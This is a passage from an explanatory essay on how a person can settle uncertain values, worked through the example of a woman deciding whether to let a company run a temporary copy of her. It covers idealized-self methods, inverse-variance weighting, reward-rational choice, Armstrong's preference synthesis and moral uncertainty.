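- **Choose a method that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes**, such as giving her full information. More facts don't show her how to weigh two things she wants for their own sake, or how much simplicity to demand of her principles. She might also reach different values if she learned the same facts in a different order.
- **Use the improvements she now favours.** She may be as divided about these as about everything else. She may also be wrong about them, and this method leaves no way to correct her.
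- **Use the improvements her improved self would favour.** This is circular, since she needs to know which self to ask. Almost any process can pass the test, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. She could ask what ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten checking every step. But a hundred copies might catch something that ten missed, and a million years might change the answer again.

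Carlsmith accepts that all the reasonable methods might still give the same answer, and adds that partial agreement could be enough. It's unlikely that many of a person's improved selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so she can be confident that those would be mistakes. One of his readers pointed out that relying on agreement is risky for anyone with firm convictions, because she might give up something she cares about for a process whose result turns out to be arbitrary.

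On Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson suggests that someone whose values changed a lot when she examined them should expect large changes in future. He says he once pursued the usual marks of status and gradually came to care more about other kinds of success. A person's history is a rough guide to how much her values may change, but it doesn't show whether the changes would be improvements.

Carlsmith concludes that people can't spend their lives trying to match a self they would become under ideal conditions. At some point they have to choose, and by choosing they partly create who they are. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. What the friend would value under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond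 to it.

### Deciding within the range

The woman may be able to answer the company even if she has no exact value for the copy's ending. By the earlier calculation, she should accept only if that ending is a loss of less than 4. Suppose she tries many starting points and finds that she could settle on any figure from 6 to 9. The exact number may not exist until she picks one, but she should refuse with any figure in that range. If her range ran from 1 to 8 instead, neither accepting nor refusing would contradict any value she already has.

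An improved self can also help her without deciding for her. She can reject any figure in her range that depends on a factual mistake, such as believing that the copy feels nothing. If her imagined advisors still disagree, perhaps because some care about minds and others about memories, she can use their reasons but has to choose between them herself.

She could accept because the sun is shining, which is one of Hanson's extremes. Or she could ask what each choice would commit her to. Suppose she has spent years visiting an uncle with severe dementia because she believes that he is still there and matters, even though his memories are gone. If she adopted the memory rule to get her paperwork done, she would have to see those visits differently or admit that she was making an exception for her own convenience. After some thought, she might decide that she had been visiting out of loyalty to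 the man he used to be, and adopt the rule anyway. She would still be making a new value, but one that took her uncle into account.

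## How to weigh the sources together

Suppose the woman's sources conflict on whether she should accept the company's offer. She rates how strongly each one supports accepting, from 0 to 10, where 5 means she is indifferent. Her past actions, such as refusing to have her dog cloned, get a 3, and her choice intuition gets a 7. Her friends and family, who have imagined the same offer for themselves, average 5. She also gives each rating an error variance σ², as she did for her ratings of promises.

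A standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance:

estimate = Σ(rᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

| Source | Reading (r) | Error variance (σ²) | Weight (1/σ²) | Reading × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Choice intuition | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Associates' data | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The weights add up to 1, so the estimate is 5.5 and she accepts. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, no other weighted average of these readings has a smaller error variance. (Partial pooling is the same calculation with a group's average as one of the readings.)

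Then she reflects that nothing in her life has trained her intuition about copies, and she raises the variance she assigns it from 2 to 12. Its weight falls to 1/12 and the estimate falls to 4.4, so she refuses. With the same readings, her answer depends on whether she sets the variance of her intuition above or below 4.

She can't tell from the readings which variance is right, because answers of 3, 5 and 7 would be unsurprising with either. As with the promises, she needs other evidence of how reliable her judgement is. She should also choose the variances before she calculates the estimate, or she may pick the ones that give her a reason to finish her paperwork.

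Both estimates are fairly uncertain. The variance of each estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, so the standard deviation is 1 in the first calculation and 1.3 in the second. If the errors follow a bell curve, each estimate has roughly a two in three chance of falling on the same side of 5 as her true value.

### Errors that several sources share

Her friends have never dealt with a copy either, so if inexperience is a reason to distrust her intuition, it is also a reason to distrust theirs. Suppose the extra variance of 10 comes from an error that she and her friends share, perhaps from their common culture. She should first combine her 7 and their 5 using the separate variances of 2 and 4, which gives 6.3 with a variance of 1.3. She then adds 10 to that variance for the shared error. When she averages the result with her past actions, the estimate falls to 3.9.

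Her past actions didn't involve copies of people, so the estimate of 3 depends on treating a cloned dog as a similar case. If that analogy could be just as far off, for unrelated reasons, she should add 10 to the variance of this estimate too.

| What she assumes | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original variances, independent errors | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Only her intuition is untrained | 4.4 | 1.3 |
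| Her friends share the extra error | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Her past actions are also a poor guide | 4.8 | 2.5 |

In the last row she would still refuse, but she learns very little from her sources because the estimate is so close to 5 and the error is so large.

She could also count the same evidence several times under different names. Suppose she starts with the distrusted intuition of 7, notices that it fits a pattern she likes, finds a principle that matches the pattern, and fits a simple rule to the same judgements. If she enters all four as separate readings of 7, each with a variance of 12, the estimate rises from 4.4 to 5.2 and she accepts. Her approval of the pattern may be new evidence, but the principle and the fitted rule mostly repeat evidence she has already counted.

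If she thinks the prospect of a free day biases her intuition upwards by 1.5 points, she should subtract 1.5 before averaging. With the original variances, this lowers the estimate from 5.5 to about 4.8. If she raised the variance instead, the biased intuition would count for less but still pull the estimate upwards. If she isn't sure how large the bias is, she should subtract her best guess and also raise the variance.

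### Treating all evidence as choices

The weighted average needs every source as a number on one scale, but much of the evidence about a person doesn't come that way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general method. They were asking how a robot could learn what people want from many kinds of behaviour, including instructions, corrections and someone switching it off. Their answer is to treat each of these as a choice:

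1. List the options the person had, including any that nobody mentioned.
2. Work out what each option would lead to, so that it can be given a worth.
3. Assume that she was more likely to choose better options, using the exponential rule from the discussion of past actions.
4. Use that probability to update one's beliefs about her values.

Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so an observer can infer that she would rather it stayed where it was than finished what it was doing. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path is also evidence of people's preferences, since they have presumably chosen to walk around it.

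Suppose the woman writes on the company's form, "Don't let it see a clock." The company could comply by never starting the copy, but if she had wanted that, she could have written "Don't start it." Her request is therefore some evidence that she would accept a copy that can't see a clock. Suppose such a copy is worth either 1 more or 1 less to her than no copy. With a reliability of 1 in the exponential rule, she would choose the request over a refusal 73% of the time if the copy is worth more and 27% of the time if it is worth less. The request therefore multiplies the odds that she favours the copy by about 2.7.

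This depends on what her options were. If the form had only a box for special requests, she might have asked for the same thing whatever she thought of the offer, so her request should barely change the odds. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses the unspoken options wrongly can misjudge what a person wants.

The method combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind of evidence has its own reliability, which works much like the inverse variance. The multiplication is valid only if the pieces are independent given her values, meaning that someone who already knew her values couldn't use one piece to predict another. If she repeats the request to her sister because the same magazine article is still on her mind, multiplying by 2.7 again would count the article twice. The method can handle many more kinds of evidence than the weighted average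 can, but common causes are still a problem.

Jeon and colleagues found that in simulated environments, demonstrations of the desired behaviour were the most informative feedback at first, while comparisons between two options became more useful later, for fine adjustments. They also suggest treating the kind of feedback a person gives as a choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it, perhaps because she thought a correction wouldn't be enough. But they caution that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with worse goals than a designer would have written by hand.

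Some critics reject the model of the person altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and argues that a utility function leaves out values that may not be comparable. If the woman can't compare a copy's life with her own free time, she has no worths to use in step 3.

### When one source corrects another

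If two sources conflict because a person has misread one of them, she shouldn't average them. In their energy survey, Liscio and colleagues used residents' written reasons to correct what their choices seemed to show. They began with a table of the values each policy usually served, based on what residents in general had written. To rank one resident's values, they added up the points she had given to the policies serving each value.

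In one of their examples, a resident scores 100 for cost-effectiveness and 80 for cooperation. Suppose she gave 30 points to leaving energy to the market, a policy that usually serves both values, but cited only cooperation as her reason. The method stops counting those 30 points towards cost-effectiveness, which falls to 70, and cooperation becomes her highest value.

They also designed a program that would first question the residents whose choices and reasons conflicted most, to check whether it had interpreted them correctly. In a test on the existing survey data, this method did about as well as standard ways of choosing whom to question.

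The woman's estimate of 3 may also rest on a misreading of why she refused to clone the dog. If she found an old note showing that she refused because of the price, she should drop that estimate. Combining the other two with their original variances would give 6.3.

### Preferences about preferences

So far, the woman has decided from outside the calculation which readings to trust. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two authors of the theorem on values and mistakes, wanted a person's own views about her preferences to be part of the calculation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about his research agenda, an AI system would do most of the work of inferring what someone prefers, and people would supply the assumptions it needs. The plan runs roughly like this:

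1. Collect her *partial preferences*. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, and has a weight for how strongly she feels. Short questions can bring these out without steering her much.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to situations she hasn't thought about.
3. Use her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her preferences, to raise or lower the weights. Wanting to be more generous is one example.
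4. Add everything up into a single utility function.

She may also have preferences about the procedure, such as wanting a simple result, and these can change how the steps work. Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply.

Armstrong's plan assumes that people's preferences exist in the mental models they use to think about the world. This assumption lets him get around the theorem, which concerns behaviour alone. He acknowledges that he chose the assumption, and that the procedure constructs the resulting utility function rather than discovers it.

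*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the plan for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The strength of the robot's preferences varies with the wording of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation. One meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, is stronger than the robot's preferences about objects on the conveyor belt, so those disappear. A preference about the procedure then reduces each weight by its standard deviation.

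The woman could try something similar, with invented weights.

| Partial preference | Favours | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished paperwork over unfinished paperwork | Accepting | 6 | 1 |
| No dread over a copy's dread | Refusing | 4 | 1 |
| No copy ending over a copy ending | Refusing | 3 | 3 |

If she uses the averages, refusing wins by 7 to 6. If she subtracts the standard deviations, accepting wins by 5 to 3, because the score for her concern about the ending drops to zero. If she also wants her own convenience to count for less when someone else bears the burden, and this lowers the paperwork score by 3, refusing wins by 3 to 2.

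Subtracting the standard deviation is hard to defend here. It lowers her estimate of how much the copy's ending matters only because she is unsure of it. Weighting by inverse variance instead makes an unreliable estimate count for less than other estimates of the same thing. The copy's ending and the paperwork are separate concerns, so uncertainty about one is no reason to favour the other.

Missing comparisons also cause problems. The robot has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and a blue egg anywhere else, so the procedure gives the two groups the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get positive values, which *Full toy model for preference learning* calls odd. The woman may also lack a comparison between copies and everything else she cares about, and a similar default would give her a number she has no reason to accept. Comparisons can also run in a circle.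 *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast.

The robot's preferences were written by hand, so the example shows how the calculation works but not whether anyone could extract a real person's preferences this way. Most of the follow-up consists of further posts and criticism. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people are unreliable judges of how to combine their preferences and often recommend rules that would be disastrous if followed. A commenter under *A theory of human values* asks about someone who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. To respect that wish, the program would apparently have to learn to do philosophy itself. In his reply, Armstrong mentions a related problem he was still working on, which is how to handle meta-preferences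 that people hold confidently but in ignorance.

*Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a summary of the plan, acknowledges that any way of handling contradictory and incomplete preferences will be contentious. One commenter suggests inferring a person's preferences under several theories of how the mind works and relying most on the preferences that appear under all of the theories.

### Keeping several rules

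The woman could also decide without settling on one set of values. Philosophers who study *moral uncertainty* ask how to act when several moral views seem plausible. In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend treating this much like uncertainty about facts, as long as the views can be compared. A person gives each view a probability, then chooses the option with the highest expected value, as in standard decision theory.

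Suppose the offer is worth 4 before she counts the copy's ending, as in the earlier calculation, and she is unsure which of her three rules about the ending is right.

| Rule | Probability | Loss from the ending | Net worth of accepting | Probability × net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind rule | 35% | 10 | −6 | −2.1 |
| Adding the losses | 20% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory rule | 45% | 0 | +4 | +1.8 |

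The total is −0.3, so she narrowly refuses, even though the most probable rule favours accepting. The mind rule is less likely to be right, but she would lose more by ignoring it if it were.

If she followed the most probable rule, her answer would depend on how finely she divides her rules, and it shouldn't. At 45%, the memory rule is the most probable, so she would accept. But suppose she notices that it comes in two versions, one about memories and one about character, and gives each half of the 45%. Both versions favour accepting, yet she would have to refuse, because the mind rule is now the most probable single rule.

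Keeping the rules separate also preserves information that an average loses. The expected loss from the ending is 4.3, but none of her rules gives that figure. If she kept only the 4.3 and later became convinced that a mind matters apart from its memories, she wouldn't know what to change. With separate rules, she can lower the probability of the memory rule and leave the others as they are.

### Comparing worths across rules

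The total of −0.3 depends on measuring all three rules in the same units. If she halves every worth under the mind rule, the rule's ranking of the options stays the same, but its net worth for accepting becomes −3. The total then rises to 0.75, so she accepts. The ranking doesn't show which scale is right.

One solution is to rescale the worths each rule assigns so that they vary equally across the available options. With only two options, the gap between them is then the same size under every rule that favors one, so the 45% for accepting outweighs the 35% for refusing. This stops a rule from winning just because it assigns large numbers. But it also gives a rule under which the choice barely matters as much influence as one under which the wrong choice would be a tragedy, and the scaling can change when someone adds another option.

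The same difficulty arises when two desires conflict. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier attempt at combining values, gives the example of wanting to eat bacon and wanting to stay slim. Its method starts with some arbitrary choices, which later steps can modify.

The woman can compare her three rules more easily than someone can compare whole moral theories, because all three match her ratings of the same familiar cases, such as an ordinary death. Those shared cases put the rules on a common scale. She can't halve the worths the mind rule assigns, for example, without contradicting her rating of an ordinary death. A rule from a philosopher's book wouldn't be on that scale until she worked out what it implied about her familiar cases.

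Extreme rules are harder to handle. If she gives a 1% probability to a rule on which ending a copy is a loss of 10,000, it adds 100 to the expected loss and outweighs everything else. She could ignore very small probabilities or limit how bad anything can be, but both are controversial, and she would have to choose the cut-off. Someone might also be unsure which method of handling uncertainty to use, and would then face the same problem in choosing between methods.

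### Steps that leave room to learn

If the woman could find out which rule was right before answering, she would accept under the memory rule and otherwise refuse or be indifferent. Finding out would be worth 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 to her, compared with 0 for refusing now. She should therefore be willing to give up something to delay the decision if she expects to learn from the delay. But if waiting a month would cost 1 in late fees and she had only an even chance of finding the answer, the wait would be worth 0.5 × 1.8 − 1 = −0.1, and she should refuse now.

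Economists have a similar argument about land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when building on wild land can't be undone and more information is coming, even someone who isn't averse to risk has an extra reason to wait, because they can still build later.

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the sorting robot faces a similar decision when strange objects start to arrive, some alive or floating. It can press a button to stop them. A robot that cares only about putting eggs and cubes in bins has no reason to press it, because it can ignore everything else. One that also dislikes letting eggs or cubes leave on the belt might press it, since it can't tell whether the strange objects count. But pressing it makes sense only if possible losses in unclear cases matter more than possible gains. The woman needn't weigh them that way, and if she avoided every strange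 case, she would also give up any benefits those cases might bring.

She could use a delay to ask herself better questions. A commenter under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* recommends finding every reasonable way to extend someone's values, then asking them about the cases where the extensions disagree. The post's author replies that people give contradictory answers about those cases. Similarly, her intuitions are least trained to answer the questions on which her rules about the copy disagree.

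Jeon and colleagues choose questions by how much the answer should reduce the observer's uncertainty, which takes both problems into account. Suppose two rules are equally probable, so that one bit of information would identify the right rule with certainty. If her answer to a question would match the right rule 90% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits. If it would match only 60% of the time, it provides about 0.03 bits, and she would need around 18 such questions, with independent errors, to learn as much. She may learn more from one question about an experience she has had than from many about imaginary copies, even if it separates the rules less directly.

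It can be hard to tell which steps are reversible. A trial with a one-hour copy is shorter than a full day, but under the mind rule it still ends a conscious mind. She could ask the company to pause the copy in the evening and store it. Under the memory rule, the only cost to her is the storage, and under the mind rule, pausing may avoid the loss if the company restarts the copy later. But if nobody ever restarts it, the pause may be no different from an ending. Before agreeing, she would need to know who will pay for the storage and what happens to the copy if the company closes.
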